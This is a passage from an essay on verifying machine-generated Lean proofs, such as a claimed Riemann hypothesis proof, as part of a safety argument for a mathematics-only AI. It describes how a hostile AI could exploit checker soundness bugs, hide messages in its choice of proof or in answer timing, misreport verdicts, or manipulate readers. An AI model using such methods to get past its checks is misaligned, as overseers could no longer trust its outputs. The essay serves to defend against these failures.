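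The user next compiles the solution in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. Comparator's sandbox lets the build read the whole disk but write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder. This protects the challenge and the checking tools from the submitted code. The code can still read private files, so users should keep those off the machine.

The user can then search for placeholders and added axioms. A missing step anywhere in the proof appears in the axiom list as `sorryAx`. The user must judge any other unfamiliar entries. In a December 2025 post on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute accepted that an axiom might stand in for an important earlier result that was too hard to formalise, but he thought every added axiom made a proof twice as hard to trust.

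Some entries in the list mean that the proof uses native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it in the kernel. This is faster, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Independent checkers cannot recheck such a step because they have no access to the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fake proof that exploited a disagreement between native and ordinary evaluation. When a proof comes from an untrusted author, the safest policy is to accept it only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

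So far the user has relied on Lean's output, which the untrusted code might have altered when it ran. Comparator therefore writes the challenge and the solution to proof exports and does the rest of its work on those files, outside the sandbox. An export contains no tactics, so checking it does not run any of the author's code.

Comparator then compares the two statements, including every definition they use directly or indirectly. This catches an author who redefines the natural numbers or the plus sign to make an easy theorem look like Fermat's. It would also catch Sonny's three altered definitions if the challenge used the proper ones. Comparator also checks the axioms again, this time in the exported proof.

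Finally, several checkers go through the whole exported proof. Lean now comes with four besides its official kernel: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The `--paranoid` option runs them all, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, his account of creating con-leche, that it helps to use more than one checker because a bug in one will hopefully be absent from the others.

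Breitner adds that by 2026 people had begun to wonder whether an AI agent might look for a bug in the kernel to avoid writing a hard proof. He had not seen an agent do this without being asked. That is encouraging, but it is evidence only about today's agents.

People can use a simpler command, `lake check`, to recheck their own project when they have no separate challenge to compare it with. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the command exports the project and rechecks the result inside a sandbox. Users must pass `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` to turn the sandbox off.

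Once the challenge exists, the checking doesn't need a human judge. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation accepts or rejects solutions based only on Comparator's result, so the operators of a mathematics-only system could apply the same test to every proof it produced.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from the well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

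On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier 2026), he released a four-page note with only fragments of the argument and an archive of about 17 million lines of Lean without comments. He chose not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude, which had run past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians normally referee a proof by reading it, which was impossible here, so the case for accepting the theorem depended almost entirely on machine checking.

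Stating the theorem was the easy part, because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis and Alpöge's main theorem used it. In ordinary language, the definition is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Small details in the code affect what the statement means. The code describes the trivial zeros as −2(n + 1) for a natural number n. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which spoiled the version of Fermat's Last Theorem above, but adding 1 makes this list start correctly at −2. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and the zeta function has no proper value at 1. The fraction 1/2 would round down to 0 if Lean treated it as a natural number, but Lean treats it as a real number because the real part of s is one.

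Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition long before the proof existed. The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, so the prover could not have chosen a convenient version. The zeta function itself has a longer definition elsewhere in Mathlib, and the library's many theorems about the function are further evidence that that definition is right. Maier also reports that volunteers combined the new proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

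### How volunteers checked it

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is a public record of Andrew Sutherland's checks at MIT. By 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement, all 175,187 modules (Lean source files) had compiled without errors. The main theorem and four related ones depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had edited the library that contains the definition.

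Dozens of other people compiled the archive and got the same proof export. This makes it very unlikely that the result came from a fault or an intruder on one person's computer, but it does not rule out malicious source code that behaved the same way on every computer. According to Maier, a further build closed a gap in the first day's checks by running in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and it produced exactly the same export.

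Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib and stated the theorems without proofs. Two separately written tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that the archive proved the same statements.

The independent checkers ran next. Nanoda accepted the export, a 61.6-gigabyte file, in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the export (definitions, theorems and the like) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. Lean4lean, which worked from the compiled files, accepted 175,182 modules at the first attempt and stopped on the other five when it reached its step limit. It accepted those too after Sutherland raised the limit.

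The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict on the proof because it used a kind of definition they did not support. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof. Neither the missing support nor the step limit counts against the theorem, because a checker that stops without a verdict has not found an error. But people who keep adjusting a checker until it accepts a proof should be sure that they are not loosening its rules. Raising a step limit does not loosen them, since it only lets the checker apply the same rules for longer. Support for a new kind of definition adds code that could be wrong, which is a good reason to want other checkers as well.

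Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so an AI from the company whose model had helped find the proof also helped check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used the same agent for a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The checkers give the same verdict whoever runs them, but a dishonest agent could misreport it. Both mathematicians published enough for others to repeat the checks. Sutherland's page gives the export, a fingerprint that identifies it exactly, and a few commands that anyone can run without an AI.

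### The certificate, one day later

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The certificate answers yes to each of Buzzard's four questions, and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed it.

It lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. According to Maier, however, neither the official kernel's runs on the full export nor the kernel stages of the Comparator run, for which Buzzard was waiting, had finished by the morning of 22 November. The official kernel had by then accepted every module in compiled form, which is the third level of the official guidance, not the fourth. The unfinished runs were a small reason for doubt, because several independent checkers had accepted the export itself and an error would have had to escape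 all of them.

A shorter proof soon made them almost irrelevant. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a rewritten version with identical theorem statements. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator in paranoid mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it, counting the hardened version of the official kernel. The Waterloo computers did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. A theorem needs only one valid proof, so anyone who doubts the 17 million lines can rely on the shorter version.

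This case is about as strong as evidence for premise 2 of the safety argument can be. An AI system helped produce a proof that nobody could read, and within a day experts had enough evidence to accept the theorem without trusting the AI or its human partner. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", and it is hard to see how a human referee could have added to that confidence.

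The conditions for checking were unusually good, however. The statement fits on two lines and was already in Mathlib, and the problem was so famous that dozens of people with powerful computers stopped other work to check the proof. OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers of the previous month got less attention. Buzzard wrote in mid-November that, for many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet systematically asked his four questions. He had no reason to think the code would fail, and nothing prevented people from running the tests.

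### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate establishes that the Riemann hypothesis follows from Lean's standard axioms. The four related theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in arithmetic progressions, just as they use the zeta function to study all primes. The theorems do not cover the broader families of functions that some mathematicians include in the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

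It did not give anyone an understanding of the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier concluded in late November that nobody could explain it from end to end. Rubinstein wrote a draft guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, of 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, but it proves none of these outright and relies on the Lean code for them. Mathematicians value proofs largely for ideas that they can use elsewhere, so for them much of the work remained.

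The lack of understanding matters less for the safety argument. But because the people who certified the theorem had not read the proof, they could not have noticed anything else of interest in it, such as a method with worrying applications.

The certificate also does not show who did what, because the proof would be equally valid however the work was divided. 刘 (2026) reports in *黎曼猜想证明获认证*, a Chinese news article on the certification, that Alpöge first steered the search towards a suitable approach and that Claude was advancing much faster than he was by the end. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea. The public records of their work do not show which ideas Claude had on its own and which came from him.

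Liu also points out that formal verification differs from traditional review by mathematicians. After the certification, the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules for the million-dollar prize require formal publication, at least two years for scrutiny, and broad acceptance by mathematicians.

### What checking costs

Finding a proof usually takes much more work than checking it, but checking proofs of this size still takes a lot of computing power. When Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in 2026, the company asked Buzzard to look at the code. He tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own computer, which quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the work until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

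That was a reasonable solution between parties who trusted each other. It would work poorly if the proof came from an untrusted supplier, who could control what their own machine displays. The person checking the proof would then need a machine from someone else, and few mathematicians have one that large.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the 13.4 million lines took Buzzard nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. To look for signs of cheating, he asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof. He inspected the results, about a hundred lines, and they only defined a convenient tactic. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* adds that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and that a comparator matched its statement to Mathlib's. Anthropic's more detailed report lists Comparator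 and nanoda as external checkers.

Compiling is the heaviest part of the work, but most users can skip it. Once someone has published a proof export, others can check that file directly and compare its theorem with a trusted statement. Sutherland estimates that the full procedure for the original Riemann proof takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Con-leche alone needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes. This is within reach of a university department, though not of an ordinary laptop.

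Skipping the compilation does not make the theorem any less certain. If the checkers accept an export and its statement is the right one, the theorem is proved, wherever the file came from. Reproducing the build shows only that the export came from the published source code. The operators of a mathematics-only system could therefore accept only exports. They would never have to run anything the system wrote, and would need the sandbox only as a precaution against faults in the checkers.

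The size of a proof also depends on how much effort someone puts into shortening it. The rewritten Riemann proof appeared five days after the original and took much less work to compile and check. If AI systems can routinely shorten their own proofs like this, operators could set a maximum length and reject anything longer. They would lose some theorems, but the remaining proofs would be short enough for many people to check.

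Proofs and libraries are mostly getting longer. De Moura warned in October that the current way of running external checkers would not scale to the largest developments. Mathlib had 2.5 million lines, Tau Ceti had over 3 million, and a project on a single result, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, had more than 50 million. Members of the Lean community were proposing libraries of over a billion lines. At the original Riemann proof's ratio of export size to lines, a billion lines would produce an export of about 3.6 terabytes.

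de Moura wants two improvements. One is a binary format for exports, which would take less space than the present text files. The other is incremental checking, so that an external checker could examine only what had changed since its last run. Without it, a checker has to start from the beginning each time a library grows. A system that added thousands of theorems a day to a large library would soon outpace its checkers, and its operators would be tempted to accept a successful build and a clean axiom list. Those are the two weakest checks in the official guidance, and both assume an honest author.

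## How far the checker itself can be trusted

Every check on the Riemann proof ended with a program accepting a file, and programs have bugs. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. People usually demonstrate one by getting the checker to accept a proof of False, a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone with a proof of False can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation in one more line.

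For years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. Breitner writes that this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them.

### The errors that AI found in 2026

In March, experts working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and two in nanoda, the independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. They found none in Lean's official kernel.

On 22 July Lean's developers released a patch for a soundness bug in that kernel. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a hostile program could exploit it only while running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The recommended procedure, which uses Comparator, was not vulnerable.

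The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that had no missing steps. The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report (De Moura 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Comparator gave no protection this time, according to Lean's release notes for that day's patch.

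Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more. By 1 August an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found further programming mistakes in the kernel, which took six changes to fix. Later that month OpenAI's internal models found three more ways to prove False. Lean's developers blocked them by 21 August, and de Moura published a second postmortem three days later.

| Fixed in 2026 | Error | Where it was | How other checkers fared |
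|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Bug found with GPT-5.6 Sol | Official kernel | The Comparator procedure was not vulnerable |
| 28 July | Unchecked parameter, used in the Collatz "disproof" | Official kernel | lean4lean had the same bug; nanoda did not, but its week-old version had another |
| By 1 August | Further programming mistakes | Official kernel | nanoda caught all of them |
| By 21 August | Faulty memory of equality tests | Official kernel | nanoda caught both known exploits |
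| By 21 August | Faulty test for propositions | Official kernel | nanoda accepted the bad proof; lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
| By 21 August | Overflowing counter | Lean's runtime | Checkers that do not use this runtime were unaffected |

None of this casts much doubt on the mathematics that people have formalised in Lean. Triggering the three August errors required deliberately constructed input, which an honest author would be very unlikely to produce. The errors matter for proofs from untrusted sources, and so for the safety argument.

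The March result now looks like weak evidence that the official kernel is reliable. A capable model had searched the kernel and found no errors, but within five months newer models had found several. A failed search mainly shows that any errors were too hard for that model to find. If the system under suspicion is stronger than every model that has searched the kernel, those searches give its operators little assurance that it will not find errors the others missed.

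### A parameter that escaped type checking

The Collatz error was in how the kernel handled inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. In a nested definition, the new type appears inside an existing one. A family tree might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees, so "family tree" appears inside "list". For such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a list that holds only family trees.

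"List" has a parameter, which is the type of the items in the list. Some types have a parameter that never appears in the contents of their members, which programmers call a phantom parameter. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped phantom parameters and never checked the expressions the author had supplied for them. An attacker could therefore supply an expression that broke the typing rules. Lean's guarantee depends on every expression having the correct type, and one exception was enough to derive a contradiction.

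Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger this error, because the part of Lean that turns source code into proof objects checks the parameter first. The attacker had to write a metaprogram, code that sends a definition directly to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura called this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or modify the computer's memory. The de Bruijn criterion shows why he is right. If the guarantee depends on another program filtering out bad input before it reaches the kernel, that program is part of the trusted base, however small the kernel is.

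In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who first developed the proof assistant Isabelle, explains that the kernels of Isabelle and the related HOL systems contain only a few basic principles. Their developers construct inductive types from those principles outside the kernel. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's kernel takes inductive types as basic, so a mistake in handling them can make the system unsound. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

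Several of the 2026 errors involved inductive types, which supports Paulson on this point. Breitner thinks the theory behind nested types was always plausible, but he agrees that the code involves "hairy bookkeeping" where errors are more likely. On 17 August he announced lean-inductive-models, a tool that constructs Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the results obey the expected rules. This is close to what Paulson recommends, and it shows that the approach can work in Lean.

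Paulson also argues that proof objects, the complete proofs that Lean stores and exports, are unnecessary. The HOL systems don't need to keep proofs because their programming language lets other code create theorems only through the kernel's rules. This design is good for people who trust the code they run, but it suits a mathematics-only system less well, because its operators want to check proofs without running anything the system wrote. To do that, they need the proofs in a file.

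### An equality test that depended on earlier questions

The kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are equal by calculation, as 2·1 + 1 and 3 are. Its test is sound, meaning that any two expressions it accepts as equal are equal, but incomplete, meaning that it rejects some equal expressions.

As a simplified example, suppose a test can recognise two expressions as equal only if they are at most one step of calculation apart. If A is one step from B, B is one step from C, and A is two steps from C, the test answers yes for A and B, yes for B and C, and no for A and C. The test is therefore not transitive, even though equality is, meaning that if A = B and B = C then A = C.

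To save time, the kernel cached its successful equality tests by grouping equal expressions. Once it had found that A equals B and B equals C, all three were in one group, and a test of A against C could then succeed. That result was mathematically correct, but Lean's release notes for 21 August explain that the result of a test now depended on which tests had come before. The same kernel could accept an expression at one point in a file and treat it as something else at another.

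*Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, an entry on the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean checkers, describes how such a disagreement leads to a contradiction. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must forbid reading data out of a proof. Otherwise two "equal" proofs could contain different data. In the test, the kernel treats a type as a proposition at one point but later fails to treat it as one. An attacker can use the first result to make two objects equal and the second to read "true" out of one and "false" out of the other, which makes true equal to false.

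Lean's developers replaced the groups with a plain list of the pairs the kernel has tested, so the order no longer matters. They also fixed a second fault that the attack relied on. The function `is_prop` decides whether something is a proposition by calculating its type. If the calculation got stuck, the function returned false, and the kernel treated the expression as ordinary data. The kernel now rejects the expression. Another file contained a copy of the same faulty test, with a comment that the code should call `is_prop`, and the developers had to fix that copy separately.

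### Errors outside the kernel

The remaining August error was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs, rather than in the kernel's code. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free memory that is no longer needed. The counter had 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion values. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the counter past its limit and make the runtime free memory still in use. The kernel's rules were correct, but this could corrupt the memory that held their results, and OpenAI's models extended the error into a proof of False.

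Lean also depends on a library called GMP to calculate with very large whole numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can lead Lean to wrong results in rare cases, and some Linux releases of Lean included version 6.1.2. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, and its kernel rejects any number that would take up more than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit.

The string error behind the fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was in the runtime too. When a program requests one byte of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits found this while trying out a method of code review with GPT-5.6. The fake proof relied on native evaluation, so the policy of accepting only the three standard axioms rules it out. In April, *who watches the watchers* by kirancodes had already described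 another memory error in Lean's runtime.

The right defence against an error depends on where the error is. A second kernel with different code can catch a mistake in the first kernel's rules, even if both use the same runtime. To catch a fault in the runtime or the arithmetic library, the second checker has to run on different software. Nanoda does because it is written in Rust, but lean4lean is written in Lean and shares Lean's runtime. Catching a fault in the processor or the operating system requires running the check on a different computer.

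### How much a second checker helps

If two checkers each miss a given bad proof with probability p, and their errors are independent, both miss it with probability p². When p is one in a thousand, p² is one in a million, and a third such checker would lower the probability to one in a billion, which is why using several checkers is appealing. In slides from June, Lean (2026) argues that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

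Two checkers' errors are not independent, even when the programmers have never seen each other's work, because some bad proofs are harder to catch than others. Suppose every checker rejects 99 out of 100 bad proofs, and the remaining one depends on an obscure rule that each programmer gets wrong half the time. Each checker then misses 1 bad proof in 200. If the errors were independent, 1 bad proof in 40,000 would get past both checkers. In fact 1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 400, would get past both, which is a hundred times as many.

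Results from the Lean Kernel Arena show that different checkers can make the same mistake. The arena had five checkers in February, as Breitner reported on the Lean community's forum. By late November it had 36, including one in COBOL, one in Fortran and one in the typesetting language TeX, and it ran them all on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one, for a total of 29 wrong acceptances. Six of the 29 were for the same proof. If the errors had been spread at random across the proofs, the chance of any proof being accepted six times would have been less than one in ten thousand. The names of the six checkers suggest that they include two pairs, each made up of variants of one program, which would account for some of the overlap. None of the six comes with Lean.

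Copying from another checker makes errors overlap further. When Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean, he ported its handling of inductive types from the official kernel, so lean4lean inherited the Collatz error. Separately written checkers can also share a mistake. Nanoda has a different author and is written in a different language from the official kernel, but it accepted the bad proof that exploited `is_prop`. Anyone who had run only the official kernel and nanoda, the most natural pair at the time, would have seen both accept a proof of False.

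p describes how often a bad proof gets past a checker when nobody has designed it to, so it is not useful against an attacker who has studied both checkers and needs only one proof that gets past both. The Collatz "disproof" got past both by using two unrelated bugs. The official kernel never inspected the contents of the phantom parameter. The old version of Nanoda inspected them but failed to check a type name in one kind of expression. The proof placed an expression of that kind inside the phantom parameter.

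Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and Bailey's current version no longer had it. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested instead that models strong enough to find the bug had just become available. Either way, an attacker can read public bug reports and look for people who have not updated. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default, and its developers check daily for nanoda updates.

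On 30 July Paulson wrote that he did not know of any case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car that doesn't work either. Two days later de Moura reported the mistakes that OpenAI had found in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught. This answers Paulson's objection, although researchers were testing those bugs deliberately and nanoda did not stop a real fraud. With a second checker, an attacker must find either another bug or one that both checkers share. That makes an attack harder, but by less than p² implies when capable AI models are looking for bugs.

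### Checkers with a proof of their own

More testing could not solve the problem, since tests cover only the bad proofs someone has thought of. The official kernel now rejects all 97 of the arena's invalid proofs, partly because the arena's maintainers added the 2026 exploits to the tests after Lean's developers had fixed them. Covering the bad proofs nobody has thought of requires proving a theorem about the checker.

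In 2023, on the Lean community's forum, Carneiro separated the task into two theorems. One is that everything the kernel accepts follows from the rules of Lean's logic. The other is that these rules have a model in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, so they never lead to a contradiction. He was more worried about the first, because "in a big program there is a lot of room for trivial errors". The errors of 2026 were of the kind he worried about. De Moura described the Collatz error as a bug in the implementation, not a hole in Lean's theory, and the August errors were also programming mistakes.

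Carneiro set out to prove both for lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the checker with proofs that parts of it were correct. The checker ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel but was still fast enough to check all of Mathlib. When the Collatz error appeared, the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, which is where lean4lean had the error. De Moura says that anyone trying to complete the proof would have discovered the error. This is plausible, because the missing step would have been false, but a partly verified checker offers no special protection in its unverified parts.

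Breitner did not want to wait, so on 30 July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. A verified checker does not need this bookkeeping on each run, because its correctness proof covers every possible input.

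Breitner's further work produced con-leche, which de Moura announced in October as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the whole collection of definitions and theorems in a file. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each object of the type, in a way that respects Lean's rules.

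Lean treats a proposition as a type and its proofs as objects of that type. False is a proposition with no proofs, so the model assigns it the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set. No such member exists, so con-leche can never accept such a proof. Every theorem in an accepted environment also holds in the model, so if the model gives whole numbers their ordinary meaning, con-leche cannot accept a false theorem about them.

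The theorem is a different kind of evidence from a clean test record. If the theorem is right, con-leche accepts no bad proofs, so an attacker cannot find one that passes, however intelligent it is or however long it studies the algorithm. The verification does not make con-leche slow. On Mathlib it executes about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

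Con-leche is still a Lean program, so errors in Lean's compiler or runtime could make it give a wrong answer despite its theorem. The overflowing counter was an error of this kind. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then proved that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The proof relies on Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into the languages of proof assistants, according to Lean's website. If both checkers accept a proof, an error in compiled code could go unnoticed only if it affected Lean's tools and Rust's in the same way.

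In the arena, con-leche and con-ron accept none of the 97 invalid proofs. They reject 94 and decline to give a verdict on the other 3. They also decline 6 of the 150 valid proofs. Declining is safe as long as operators treat a declined proof as rejected.

### What the guarantee still assumes

Con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent. If set theory contained a contradiction, it would prove that everything has a model, so a proof that something has a model in set theory would guarantee nothing.

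It would be better to prove con-leche sound without this assumption, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if Lean's logic is consistent. The theorem states that a consistent system with clearly specified axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If someone proved in Lean, with no extra assumption, that a checker accepting every valid Lean proof never accepts a proof of False, they would also have proved in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent. Such a proof can exist only if the logic is inconsistent, which would make the proof worthless.

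A stronger theory can prove that Lean's logic is consistent, but the stronger theory's own consistency is then in question, because Gödel's theorem applies to it too. Carneiro's model uses the standard axioms of set theory plus an infinite series of "universes", sets so large that ordinary mathematics can take place inside each of them. These axioms go somewhat beyond what most mathematicians need, but logicians have studied such axioms for decades without finding a contradiction. An AI system that found one would have made a major discovery in logic. It could then get the checker to accept false statements, but the contradiction would also cast doubt on people's other mathematical knowledge. The consistency of these axioms is probably the least worrying assumption behind the guarantee.

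Trusting con-leche also means assuming that Lean's official kernel checked its proof correctly. This looks circular, because AI models had just found many errors in that kernel. If Claude's proof relied on a kernel bug, accidentally or deliberately, con-leche's theorem might be false. But other programs can check the proof too. The arena uses an export of con-leche as one of its valid test files, and nanoda and most of the other checkers accept it. Con-leche also accepts it, but this adds little evidence, since a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof about itself.

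As with the first premise, someone has to confirm that the theorem's formal statement covers the actual program and that its definition of a model is right. This matters more than usual because an AI system wrote the proof. But people have to do this check only once for each version of the checker, so it is far less work than checking every theorem a mathematics-only system might produce.

Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel and the logic it implements, and for each of his changes Breitner has to update con-leche to match and repair its proof. In October, de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be finished within a few months. That would add a verified checker whose code closely follows the official kernel's, so verifying it could also expose errors in the official kernel. By 3 December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed the theoretical part of the verification,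 but nobody had published it.

The other assumptions are that the checkers' software tools and hardware work correctly. Con-leche depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and con-ron depends on the Rust compiler and on Aeneas translating Rust correctly. Both depend on the operating system and the processor. Nobody has proved all of these correct, but running the two checkers on different kinds of computer makes a shared fault unlikely.

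### How strong the second premise is now

In July 2026 an attacker could use a single file to make both the official kernel and a slightly outdated nanoda accept an invalid proof. By November the Riemann proof had to pass con-leche, which cannot accept an invalid proof unless one of the assumptions fails. The proof also used Lean 4.33.1, which contained the August repairs. The Lean and Mathlib communities cited the verified checkers in response to the worry that the proof might exploit a flaw in Lean's logic itself.

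The second premise is now the best supported of the five, provided operators follow the full procedure. This means using current versions of con-leche, con-ron and at least one checker with a separate design, and rejecting any proof on which the checkers' results differ or any checker gives no verdict. Some valid theorems would be rejected as a result. A false theorem could get through only if the same fault affected several layers of separately built software, or if people had misunderstood what had been proved about the checkers. The probability of this is hard to estimate, but low enough that a hostile system would do better to attack one of the other premises.

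A single run of the official kernel gives much weaker support. It is still good evidence that an honest author's proof is correct, but for a proof from a capable and possibly hostile system, it offers roughly the same protection that failed in July, apart from the bug fixes made since then.

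## What a valid proof can carry besides its theorem

The third premise of the safety argument is that only checked proofs leave the system. Even if operators enforce this strictly, the system still chooses which proof to send, because almost every theorem has many valid proofs and the checker accepts all of them. That choice could carry a message or influence the people who study the proof.

Researchers discussed this kind of problem long before AI systems could prove hard theorems. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined AI systems that only answer questions and found that even these would be hard to control. Most proposals since then have been to reduce the number of answers the system can give.

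### Narrowing the output to one bit

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this idea to its extreme. In this dialogue, Alice thinks a question-answering AI is obviously safe, while Bob worries that it could turn hostile and outwit people. Each time Bob finds a way for the AI to do harm, Alice restricts the AI further.

Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on whether the designers can give the AI that aim and no other. Alice then imagines the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for the answers, so that an AI with the wrong aim would have no machinery to act with. But the radio waves depend on the flow of electrons in the computer, and the AI might learn to control that flow through its calculations. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about the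 real hardware, so it cannot work out how its calculations affect the signal.

The AI could still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice suggests telling it nothing about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits the answer to a few bits, which is too little to persuade anyone. Bob points out that the timing of the answer can also carry information, and Alice fixes that too. The timing matters because an answer that can arrive in any second of a ten-minute period carries about nine extra bits.

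Alice now wants to ask which of two policies is better for getting the world safely past the dangers of AI. The answer is only one bit, but nobody can check it. Bob warns that a hostile AI could pick the policy that makes a later hostile AI more likely to gain control, because the two could cooperate without communicating.

In Alice's final design, the AI proves theorems that people chose in advance, using the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work", but he calls it useless.

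The design limits the output to one bit, which is too short for a message, and uses a sound verifier, which never outputs 1 without a valid proof. The policy question had no verifier to check its short answer, and a published proof is not limited to one bit. People choose the theorem in advance, so the AI also cannot decide what they learn about. The thermite presumably ensures that nobody reads the proof later or reuses a machine that the AI's file may have corrupted.

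The word "might" has to apply to the verifier too. In the comments on Christiano's 2010 essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which proposed a similar filter, jimrandomh wrote that bug-free proof checkers already existed, and jsteinhardt put the standard for very good code at one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, Lean's kernel would have had about one error, but it had several. Yudkowsky's verifier would therefore have to be the full set of checkers, including the ones with correctness proofs.

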